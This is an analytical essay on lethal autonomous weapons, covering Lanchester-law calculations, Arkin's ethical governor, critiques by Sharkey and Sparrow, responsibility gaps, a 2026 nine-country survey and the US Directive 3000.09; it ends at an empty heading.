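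Suppose fear halves the effectiveness of 100 soldiers. Their strength is 0.5 × 100², or 5,000. Machines that fight as well as calm soldiers have an effectiveness of 1, so their strength is their number squared. The square root of 5,000 is 70.7, so about 71 machines match the 100 soldiers.

Under the law, both sides' strengths also fall at the same rate as the fight goes on, so the difference between them stays constant. We can use this to calculate the disadvantage of breaking off. Suppose the soldiers fight calmly but give up after 35 losses, Johnson's figure. Their strength falls from 100² to 65², a drop of 5,775. The machines' strength falls by the same amount, so an army needs 76 of them (76² is 5,776) to have any left when the soldiers give up.

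| What fear does to 100 soldiers | Machines needed to match them |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Halves their effectiveness | 71 |
| Makes them give up after 35 losses | 76 |
| Both | 54 |

In the third row, the soldiers have nearly won when they run away from the one surviving machine. This best illustrates Johnson's point, because nothing was wrong with their shooting.

The model is less kind to his argument in another respect. Freeing soldiers from fear doubles their strength in this example, but doubling their number quadruples it. It would take only 142 frightened soldiers to match 100 fearless machines. An army that can build machines cheaply therefore gains more from their numbers than from their nerves. (Lanchester had a separate law for fights in which people can only take each other on one at a time. There strength rises in proportion to numbers, and 50 machines would match the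 100 soldiers.)

These figures hold only if a machine fights as well as a calm soldier in every other way, which is the third premise. If it is only half as good at spotting people behind a hedge or finding a way round a blocked door, its effectiveness is 0.5 and the army needs 100 machines to match 100 frightened soldiers. If it is only a quarter as good, the army needs 142.

Lanchester's law also leaves out most of what decides real battles, including cover, surprise, artillery and supplies. The halving is an invented figure, and real fear rises and falls during a fight. A more serious problem for machines is that the law assumes fighters are lost one at a time. Soldiers panic to different degrees, but a jammer or a software fault can stop many identical machines at once. If jamming disables 21 of the 71 machines before the first shot, the remaining 50 have a strength of 2,500 against the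 soldiers' 5,000.

### Machines that need some caution

Damage and jamming can stop a machine that feels no fear. Johnson's team admitted it was unsure how jamming would affect its robots, though Johnson expected that some autonomy would let them finish their missions. Machines can also fail on their own. Lin and colleagues report that in October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African cannon malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers on its own side. A human gun crew can also make a terrible mistake, but it can usually see what it has done and stop.

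Designers may therefore have to give machines rules that do some of what fear does for soldiers. Suppose 60 machines attack 100 calm soldiers who are just as effective. Under Lanchester's law, the machines will have killed or wounded 11 soldiers by the time only 39 machines are left, and those 39 will kill or wound only nine more if they fight to the last. A commander who will need machines tomorrow should withdraw them at that point, and if jamming has cut the radio link, the machines need a rule for withdrawing on their own. They need similar rules for taking cover, and for returning to base when a motor starts to fail instead of running it until it burns out. The more expensive the machine, the more cautious the rules should be. A 30 per cent risk of loss costs an average of $900 for a $3,000 drone, but $6,000 for a $20,000 humanoid robot. Foundation hopes to get the price of its humanoid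 robots below $20,000 once it has built half a million.

Rules that make a robot protect itself bring back some of the weaknesses that removing fear was supposed to eliminate. If a robot takes cover whenever a bullet passes close by, an enemy can suppress it with near misses, just as he could a soldier. He may do it more reliably once he has captured a robot and worked out the rule. The robot's army still has an advantage, because it can change the rule or switch it off for one attack, which it cannot do with a soldier's fear. The size of this advantage depends on how well the designers foresaw when caution would help.

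Machines also have this advantage only over people. Russ Richards, who directed the group that ran Johnson's study, told Lawlor that he would hate to face an opponent willing to fight until every member was dead. He expected all countries to field such machines eventually. LeBlanc expects large robot armies to cancel out each other's tactical advantages. He thinks war would then become "an economic conflict", which he would welcome. In Lanchester's terms, both sides would have an effectiveness of 1, and the side that could build and deliver more machines would win.

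## The case that machines without fear would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and so kill fewer civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), he adds that they could do this without a person's full moral faculties. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further and argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war.

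### Six reasons

Arkin argues mainly that a machine has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when it is unsure. Suppose a car ignores a signal to stop and speeds towards a checkpoint at 15 metres a second, covering the last 60 metres in four seconds. Suppose also that one such car in a hundred carries a bomb, and the rest have confused or frightened drivers. Soldiers who fire every time will shoot at 99 carloads of civilians for each bomber they stop. If a robot guards the checkpoint alone, its commander can order it to hold fire, and the army will lose one robot for every hundred cars, costing an average of $200 a car if each robot is worth $20,000.

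The robot's advantage shrinks when it is guarding people. A bomb outside a barracks or a market kills them even if the robot is expendable, so the commander again has a reason to shoot early. A remotely operated robot also has the same advantage as an autonomous one, since its operator is just as safe. Arkin himself cites press reports from 2010 that blamed American drone crews for the deaths of Afghan civilians. He treats such cases as evidence of human failings, but they also suggest that keeping the operator out of danger is not enough to protect civilians.

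Arkin also argues that anger and frustration lead soldiers to commit crimes, and that designers can build robots without emotions that cloud judgement. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thinks robots need not make this mistake.

The other three concern information. Robots may eventually carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls. They can combine data from many sources faster than a person can. And a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter the soldiers from committing them. Arkin cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which many soldiers would not commit to reporting a comrade who had killed a civilian.

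Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, is Arkin's most direct critic. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) replies to Gordon Johnson that a landmine and a washing machine are not afraid either. A lack of emotion removes some causes of bad decisions but does not produce good ones, so Arkin had to design something that would.

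### The ethical governor

In 2006 Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which funded him to design software that would make an armed robot obey the laws of war. The software's main component is an "ethical governor", which *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner) describes as a bolt-on part between the robot's control software and its weapons. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

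The control software proposes an attack. The governor then turns the available information into statements, for example that the target is inside the area assigned for attacks or that it is close to a hospital. It goes further only if a person has authorised lethal force and the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If the certainty is too low, the robot can try to get a better look. The checks then run in this order:

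1. The governor compares the attack with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. If the attack would break even one of them, the governor blocks it.
2. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if the target is lawful.
3. It takes the most effective weapon and estimates the civilian harm from each position where the robot could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least harm. If that is still more than the target's importance allows, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

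In one test, a simulated drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The control software proposes to attack them, as it does with every enemy it identifies. The governor has information that the drone has identified the target, that the soldiers are inside the area where it may attack, and that they are close to a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark. The laws of war protect cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack before comparing weapons. It also sends the commander the rule that prohibited the attack.

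Arkin's team tested how its software chose between weapons in a scenario where an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The software had orders to attack, and no prohibition ruled it out. It started with a 500-pound bomb and rejected release points from which the blast would damage either building. When it found a point that spared both, it allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might die. A missile with a smaller blast might have spared them too, but in the test's invented figures it had a 20 per cent chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. The software looks for the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon that passes, so it may not find a less harmful attack that uses a weaker weapon.

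### A computed value for guilt

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin's team also designed an "ethical adaptor", which acts afterwards by taking weapons away from a robot that has done more harm than it predicted. It does this by keeping a running total that the designers call guilt. For each attack the formula is

guilt = *a* × (the sum of each kind of harm × its weight),

where *a* is 1 for an unimportant mission, 0.75 for one of medium importance and 0.5 for an important one.

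In a simulated mission of medium importance, an uncrewed helicopter bombs an enemy unit and predicts no civilian harm. Soldiers on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the robot's sensors show a badly damaged building. The designers counted each misjudgement as one level above the forecast:

| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | 0 | infinite | 0 |
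| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The results add up to 77, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 57.75. This is above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them and the helicopter continues with missiles and a gun. Its next attack also kills more civilians than predicted. The total reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until someone reviews the mission. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance. An operator can override the adaptor by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an outside review.

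Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is only the name of a variable. Sharkey compares the variable to a thermostat that cuts out at a set temperature, and thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. He is right about the name, but the variable has a purpose. The designers left emotions out because they endanger civilians, then put back one function of guilt, which is to make someone who has done harm stop and reconsider.

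The adaptor performs only part of that function. It adds guilt automatically only when the harm exceeds the forecast, so the total would not have risen if the deaths in the taxi had been predicted. It also depends on someone finding the bodies, as ground troops did in the simulation. A drone searching far behind enemy lines with its radio jammed would have to count the dead from its own camera. An attack drone that destroys itself in its first strike has no later attacks for the adaptor to restrain.

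### What nobody had built

All of this ran in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The team chose arbitrary weights and guilt limits to show that the mechanism worked, and had not yet built the part that would learn new prohibitions from a review. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and does not claim to have a system that an army could use.

The biggest missing part was reliable recognition of civilians. The governor can apply a rule against shooting civilians only if other software has already identified them. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately and report how certain they are, but acknowledge that existing technology could not do this in most situations. If the recognition software labels a farmer with a spade as a fighter with a rifle, the governor won't apply the rule against attacking civilians, and the attack can pass every later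 check. The governor is also programmed to have friendly forces take prisoner anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, which assumes that the robot can recognize these conditions.

Sparrow explains why this is hard even with good cameras. A robot has to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from any angle and while moving. It also has to work out why someone is carrying the rifle, because in some countries men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A soldier unconscious from his wounds may look exactly like one lying in ambush. People often tell such cases apart by what they expect others to do in the circumstances.

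According to Sharkey, programmers could not write a rule for recognising civilians, because the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. A learned classifier does not need a definition, because it trains on labelled examples. But people have to label those examples, and a picture of a man beside a lorry does not show whether he is loading shells or vegetables. Sharkey expected at most limited recognition in narrow circumstances within fifty years. Software has since improved faster than that at naming objects, but this helps more with identifying an umbrella than with working out what the man by the lorry is doing.

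Arkin reviewed later work for a 2017 collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School had tested software that keeps an uncrewed submarine out of forbidden areas while it completes a search. A British group had developed ways to prove mathematically that a drone will choose the most ethical plan available, using rules from civil aviation. Arkin's own laboratory had adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when relations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers go wrong. These projects encode rules people had already written, and none solves the problem of recognising a civilian. Arkin thought that use in battle was probably "a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

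### Whether proportionality is a calculation

Sharkey accepts that software can reduce the harm from an attack that someone has already decided to make. He calls this the easy proportionality problem, and notes that the American military already has a program for it, "bugsplat". If a target stands near a school with 200 children, such a program might help the military choose a bomb that kills only 50 of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing lives against a military advantage. Sharkey thinks only an accountable commander with experience of the situation can do that.

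A person has to give the governor its answer to the hard problem of how much civilian harm a target justifies. Arkin's team used a table with five levels of target importance. At the lowest level the governor allows no civilian harm, and at the highest it allows a great deal. The machine looks up a judgement that somebody made earlier. This is a fair reply to the charge that it is making moral decisions, and it comes close to meeting the ICRC's demand that people make such judgements before activation.

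However, the judgement can go out of date. Sparrow explains that the number of civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it, and whether the chance will come again. A bridge may justify the highest number while a tank column is approaching it, and the lowest an hour later when the tanks have crossed. A robot still using the old number will attack even when the civilian deaths would no longer serve any purpose. It could update the number itself only by understanding the battle, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could do this without human-level general intelligence. A commander can reduce the problem by giving the robot a short mission and a low number, but it will then let some important targets go.

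### A commander can remove the governor

A governor restrains a robot only if the army using it wants restraint. The same robot will work without the governor, or with every target set to the highest level of importance. When Arkin's project was new, the magazine Communications of the ACM noted that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon intended to use his system.

Many killings of civilians have little to do with a frightened soldier's mistake. Arkin's list of reasons armies kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and the removal of people who might fight later. He replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build it in. But a commander who wants to empty a district can order a robot that feels no hatred to attack every adult still there after noon. A few of his soldiers might refuse that order, while a robot without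 a governor would carry it out.

Arkin's design makes abuse harder to hide. Changing the stored laws of war requires two keys, so no officer could do it alone, and the governor reports each attack it blocks. An officer who shouts an illegal order leaves no such record. Soldiers also obey illegal orders often enough that their consciences are an unreliable safeguard. These are advantages in an army that investigates its own crimes, but the records protect nobody if the people who would read them also gave the orders.

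### The right comparison

Arkin compares a robot with a soldier, but most of his reasons would still apply if an army used the two together. A person could use the better sensors and combined data, and work beside a robot that reports crimes, while still deciding whether to fire. She could make that decision from a safe distance.

Suppose a soldier alone mistakes 5 civilians in 100 for fighters, and software alone mistakes 3, so the software passes Arkin's test. If the weapon fires only when both agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will wrongly attack 0.05 × 0.03 of the civilians, or 3 in 2,000. They will also miss more fighters. If each of them recognises 90 per cent of the fighters, they will agree on only 81 per cent. The case for combining them depends on whether the soldier really checks, because if she simply accepts whatever the software shows her, the rate of wrongly attacked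 civilians goes back up to 3 in 100.

Waiting for a person's approval is still a handicap in missile defence or under heavy jamming, but much less of one at a checkpoint, where soldier and robot are in contact. Sparrow points out that a robot which asks for help only in difficult cases has to know which cases are difficult, and that takes the judgement its designers did not trust it to have. Sharkey suggests comparing the robot instead with a soldier who has had better ethical training and closer monitoring, and he would rather spend the money on those.

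Sparrow also questions whether doing better than soldiers is good enough. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters, it is no defence that others kill three. We can demand that he kill none, even though soldiers rarely achieve this. Sparrow concludes that Arkin's argument works only for people who think only the number of deaths matters. His example is persuasive about a single soldier's guilt, but less so about a general who has to send either soldiers or robots into a town, because the soldiers would kill three civilians for every two the robots would kill.

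Some supporters add that civilians would choose the machines. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army, which was far more destructive. Sparrow does not think this preference is consent, because the people offering both options are threatening the civilians' lives. The preference is still evidence of which option the civilians think is more dangerous.

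### Arkin's moratorium

Arkin does not think his argument justifies using these weapons yet. He supports a moratorium, as the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns proposed in April 2013, until the technology meets international standards. Arkin would then introduce the robots gradually, alongside soldiers and in narrow situations. He has wars between states in mind and says the weapons are not a short-term option for fighting insurgents.

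Arkin considers a permanent ban premature, though he is "not averse" to one in principle. He argues that there may even be a moral duty to use robots if they turn out to save civilians. He notes that Human Rights Watch saw a similar duty to use precision-guided bombs in cities. He finds it inconsistent that the organisation wants to ban autonomous weapons before anyone has done the research. The analogy is imperfect, because a person usually chooses the target of a guided bomb. Arkin also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, and recalls that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139. He does not explain why a moratorium would be easier to enforce.

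Under a moratorium, anyone who wants to use a robot has to show that it does better than soldiers at the same task. If soldiers made errors in 5 of every 100 encounters with civilians and the robot in 3, a standard statistical test would need about 1,500 encounters per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An army could stage that many in exercises with actors, but it would be much harder to make the actors behave like frightened people in a real war, or to make the soldiers believe that they might die.

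## The case that no machine should decide to kill

Many opponents of autonomous weapons expect them to make deadly mistakes, and some also believe that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Pope Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". His successor, Leo XIV, released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), on 25 May 2026. He wrote in it that lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). His reason, as quoted by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), is that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience.

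Secular campaigners also appeal to human dignity. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, issued a joint statement with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) on 12 November, in which its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that autonomous weapons could "undermine human dignity and civilian protection". Much like the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the three organisations want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The ICRC's blog essay *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) argues that no system should select and attack a human being without "meaningful human control". Under this disputed standard, people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force.

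### Objections that a better machine would answer

Critics often combine objections to any machine that kills with objections to the machines that exist now. The joint statement lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability together. Leo has also warned of weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*. The second kind of objection, which includes bias, indiscriminate attacks and loss of control, would not apply to a hypothetical weapon that never mistakes a civilian for a fighter, recognises every surrender and stops when its operator tells it to.

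Leo appeals to conscience and rejects the idea that better software could make war ethical. He writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", as Defence Connect reports in *‘No algorithm can make war morally acceptable’*. Sparrow makes a related argument in *Robots and Respect*, that telling murder from lawful killing takes an understanding of intention, legitimacy and justice, and that no set of rules captures why murder is a great evil. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser add that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects their argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons.

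One could also reply that an autonomous weapon, like a rifle, needs no conscience if the people who built and launched it used theirs. But this argument holds only if those people are still responsible for what the weapon does after launch.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argues that they might not be. Philosophers call the problem a "responsibility gap", a phrase that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. It means a wrongful killing for which no person can fairly take the blame. Sparrow's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

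1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills people wrongly, nobody can.
3. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that the least respect we owe an enemy is for someone to answer for killing them. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, he writes, and their families have a right to know who killed them and why. In practice, courts also cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that wars produce accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

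To support the second premise, he imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knew that the soldiers wanted to surrender, and the aircraft did not malfunction. Perhaps the AI calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

We could blame the programmers if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the AI also learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

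Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander who sent the aircraft if the machine really chose its own target, because the commander's orders influenced that choice but did not determine it.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer in a way that could move other people to pity. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but the aircraft would not suffer. Supporters count a machine's inability to feel pain as a military strength, but it also makes the machine impossible to punish. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

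Sparrow finds the same problem with child soldiers. They are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but too young to understand the morality of what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to be in this position for the foreseeable future.

### Commanders who accept the blame in advance

The usual reply is that a commander can accept responsibility before the attack. Artillery officers already answer for the decision to fire, knowing that some shells will land off target. In the same way, an officer who launches a tank-hunting drone knows from its tests that it may hit a civilian lorry. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem of assigning responsibility.

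Sparrow objects to holding the officer responsible. He points out that doing so treats the weapons' choices of target like the random scatter of shells, even though supporters advertise the weapons as smart. He also thinks it unjust to punish an officer for something the officer could not control, but if armies punished no one, they would be unfair to the dead.

The reply is convincing for present weapons, and Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The drone hits a lorry because a score was above a threshold, not because it had reasons to. If such errors are common, tests or the first few strikes will reveal them, and an officer who keeps launching the drones is reckless. If they are rare and nobody could have foreseen them, they resemble the accidents that Sparrow already accepts. There could still be a gap in responsibility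 with a weapon that keeps learning after launch, but Lundgren and Wood think an army almost certainly could not field one. This objection becomes stronger as the machines become more independent, whereas most objections to autonomous weapons become weaker as the machines improve.

Sparrow's point about fairness depends on the penalty. A navy may remove a captain whose ship ran aground while he was asleep, and captains accept command on those terms. An army could treat officers who launch autonomous weapons the same way. Imprisoning an officer for a massacre he neither ordered nor foresaw would be much harder to justify. War crimes courts generally look for intent or at least recklessness, so a careful officer would probably go free, leaving the victims' families with no one to hold responsible, though they might get an explanation and some compensation.

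The problem also has a political version, which can arise even with a simple machine. Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (2026) reports that Pope Leo sees a growing tendency among leaders to "shirk responsibility" as they delegate decisions about life and death to machines. A minister can blame the software even when the general who chose the search area is clearly at fault.

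Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the gap for now, but he expects military pressure to erode the requirement. It also would not always settle who is to blame. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose software marks a friendly aircraft as hostile. If she has two seconds to decide, it is not obvious that she is responsible for shooting it down.

### A death that nobody decided on

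Even if a commander accepts the blame and the weapon kills only lawful targets, some opponents would still say that it wrongs the people it kills, because no person considered their lives before it ended them. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who proposed the moratorium that Arkin supports, and the philosopher Peter Asaro both made versions of this argument from human dignity.

Sparrow bases his version on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, we must treat him as a person and not just as part of a situation, even when we are trying to kill him. A soldier who checks whether the man in his sights is a fighter or a civilian acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be shot. If a machine does the checking, in a sense nobody decides whether the man should live or die. To Sparrow, this absence of human intention seems profoundly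 disrespectful, however accurate the machine is.

The best objection is that armies already kill people in this way. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably does not know who is there. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. If these people can still treat their victims as persons, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, because the weapon is only her tool. Sparrow accepts this for simple autonomous weapons, though he replies that the comparison may also make us more uncomfortable about mines. But while there is a ban on anti-personnel mines, there is none on cruise missiles or artillery.

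Sparrow therefore falls back on the argument that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. His example is the mutilation of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies may disagree about what counts as mutilation, and their views may change. Sparrow argues that if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses the same contempt, then it does. He adds that governments need not wait to see how well the weapons perform, because the objection is to using them at all, not to their effects.

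Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that a missile causes the same death whether a robot or a crewed helicopter fires it. Sparrow replies persuasively that if the robot is the officer's tool, her means of killing includes the robot as well as the missile, and we can judge that means as we judge poison gas.

A bigger difficulty for Sparrow is that robots might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. If so, more civilians would die when an army chose soldiers out of respect for human dignity. Someone who believes in absolute rules can accept that, just as many people reject torture even when it might save lives. But the rule against torture does not rest on a convention, as Sparrow's case does. He admits that this makes his case "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty.

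### What people in nine countries think

His argument also depends on the convention existing. Sparrow cited a survey that had found high levels of hostility to robots allowed to kill. A larger survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), has since produced more mixed results. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, with quotas for age, gender and region.

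Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average scores for three of the uses and for that statement. The midpoint of both scales is 4.

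| Country | Analysing satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
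| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous defence system had the lowest rating of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. People in the same countries agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. In China, the defence system's average rating was 4.98, the same as the average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

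The wording may be part of the explanation. "Defence system" suggests something that protects people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would have mattered more if they had described an offensive weapon. Respondents may also see the weapon as a tool, controlled by the person who switches it on and sets its limits. People who hold this view can give high scores in the last two columns without contradicting themselves. Agreeing with a general principle is also easier than applying it to a system that might protect your own army.

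Support may be lower than these averages suggest. About 12 per cent of respondents rated none of the six uses, and most of these said they could not assess them. In France, 28.5 per cent could not assess any. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in this group, so the averages leave some of them out.

Jungherr and colleagues also tested which attitudes were associated with support. Across all six uses, moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference. For the autonomous defence system alone, respondents whose opposition was one standard deviation above average gave ratings about 0.17 points lower, after controlling for their other attitudes. Respondents whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation above average gave ratings about 0.74 points higher. People who considered AI more dangerous were slightly more supportive,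 possibly because they expected rival states to use it, though the survey could not test that explanation.

These results weaken Sparrow's argument from convention. If people in eight countries out of nine had rated mutilating enemy corpses as mildly appropriate, nobody would say that a convention forbade it. The survey does support the narrower claim that people are less comfortable with AI that kills without human intervention than with AI that advises. But it did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many more people have experience of drone warfare.

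### Mercy

The machines that supporters praise for having no fear or anger also have no pity. A soldier sometimes spares an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses several soldiers' accounts of such moments. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow human being, and he did not fire. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found that he could not shoot, and his corporal also refused when Lussu asked whether he would do it.

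In both cases the enemy had not surrendered and was not wounded, so he was a lawful target. A machine that followed the laws of war perfectly could have killed both men. The argument from mercy is that war would lose a valuable kind of restraint if machines did the shooting, even if they never broke a rule. The loss is greatest where a machine replaces someone who can see the enemy, such as a rifleman or a drone pilot watching a video feed. It is smaller where the machine replaces a gunner firing at a map reference many kilometres away, who cannot see that a man is holding up his trousers.

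Designers could reply that they can program restraint. Arkin's governor could include a rule against firing at anyone who is undressed, asleep or visibly unarmed, and it would apply that rule every time. Soldiers are much less consistent. Walzer also describes how the English poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath and did not like the idea of shooting a naked man. Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German, whereas a machine with the rule would have let him live.

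However, designers can only write rules for situations they have imagined, and probably no one would have imagined Orwell's. An enemy could also easily exploit a rule that was published or predictable. If the enemy learned that robots never fire at unarmed men, it would send unarmed men to carry its ammunition, and the army using the robots would soon delete the rule. Soldiers can go on showing mercy partly because the enemy can't rely on it in this way.

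Supporters of autonomous weapons can also point out that the emotions that make soldiers merciful also make them cruel. An army that replaced soldiers with machines might lose a few acts of mercy like Orwell's and prevent some massacres. Counting lives alone would understate the case for the machines, because the people soldiers spare out of pity are lawful targets, while those they murder in anger have a right to live.

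A commander would also worry that the Austrian officer Lussu spared may have gone on to kill some of Lussu's men. Walzer does not claim that Orwell or Lussu had a duty to hold fire. If an enemy soldier has no right to mercy, a machine that kills him without mercy does not wrong him. The loss of mercy is a real drawback of using machines, but an army could accept it if the machines saved enough lives.

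## The case for autonomy within limits

People who would allow autonomous weapons within limits disagree about what the limits should be and who should set them. The Pentagon and the ICRC would both keep the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, but they disagree about weapons that search for people. The Pentagon leaves such decisions to its own senior officials, while the ICRC wants states to agree on a treaty. In 2026 an American AI company tried to keep its own limit in its military contracts and ended up suing the government in two courts.

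### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the American military's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can be a decision to use a certain weapon in a certain place for a certain purpose, as long as the person deciding takes care and follows the laws of war and the weapon's safety rules. The directive doesn't require a person to control the weapon or approve each attack, though press reports often say it does. An officer who sends the tank-hunting drone into its search area for forty minutes can comply without ever seeing a target.

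An American government paper from 2018 explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That is sensible, since a gun that protects a ship at sea and a drone that searches a town need different rules. But the word by itself excludes almost nothing, so the directive depends on its tests and reviews.

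Developers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, developers have to test it again. Three officials review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senior officials review the weapon again before an armed service can field it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover mines.

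The directive puts no type of target off limits, so officials could approve a weapon that hunts people if it passed the tests. The Pentagon sets these limits on itself and can remove them. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board appears able to waive the senior reviews, because no statute requires them. Hegseth does not seem to have revised the directive in 2026. The 2023 version was still current policy in the spring, and no later one appears to have become public. If he changes it, he has to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

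### What meaningful human control would take

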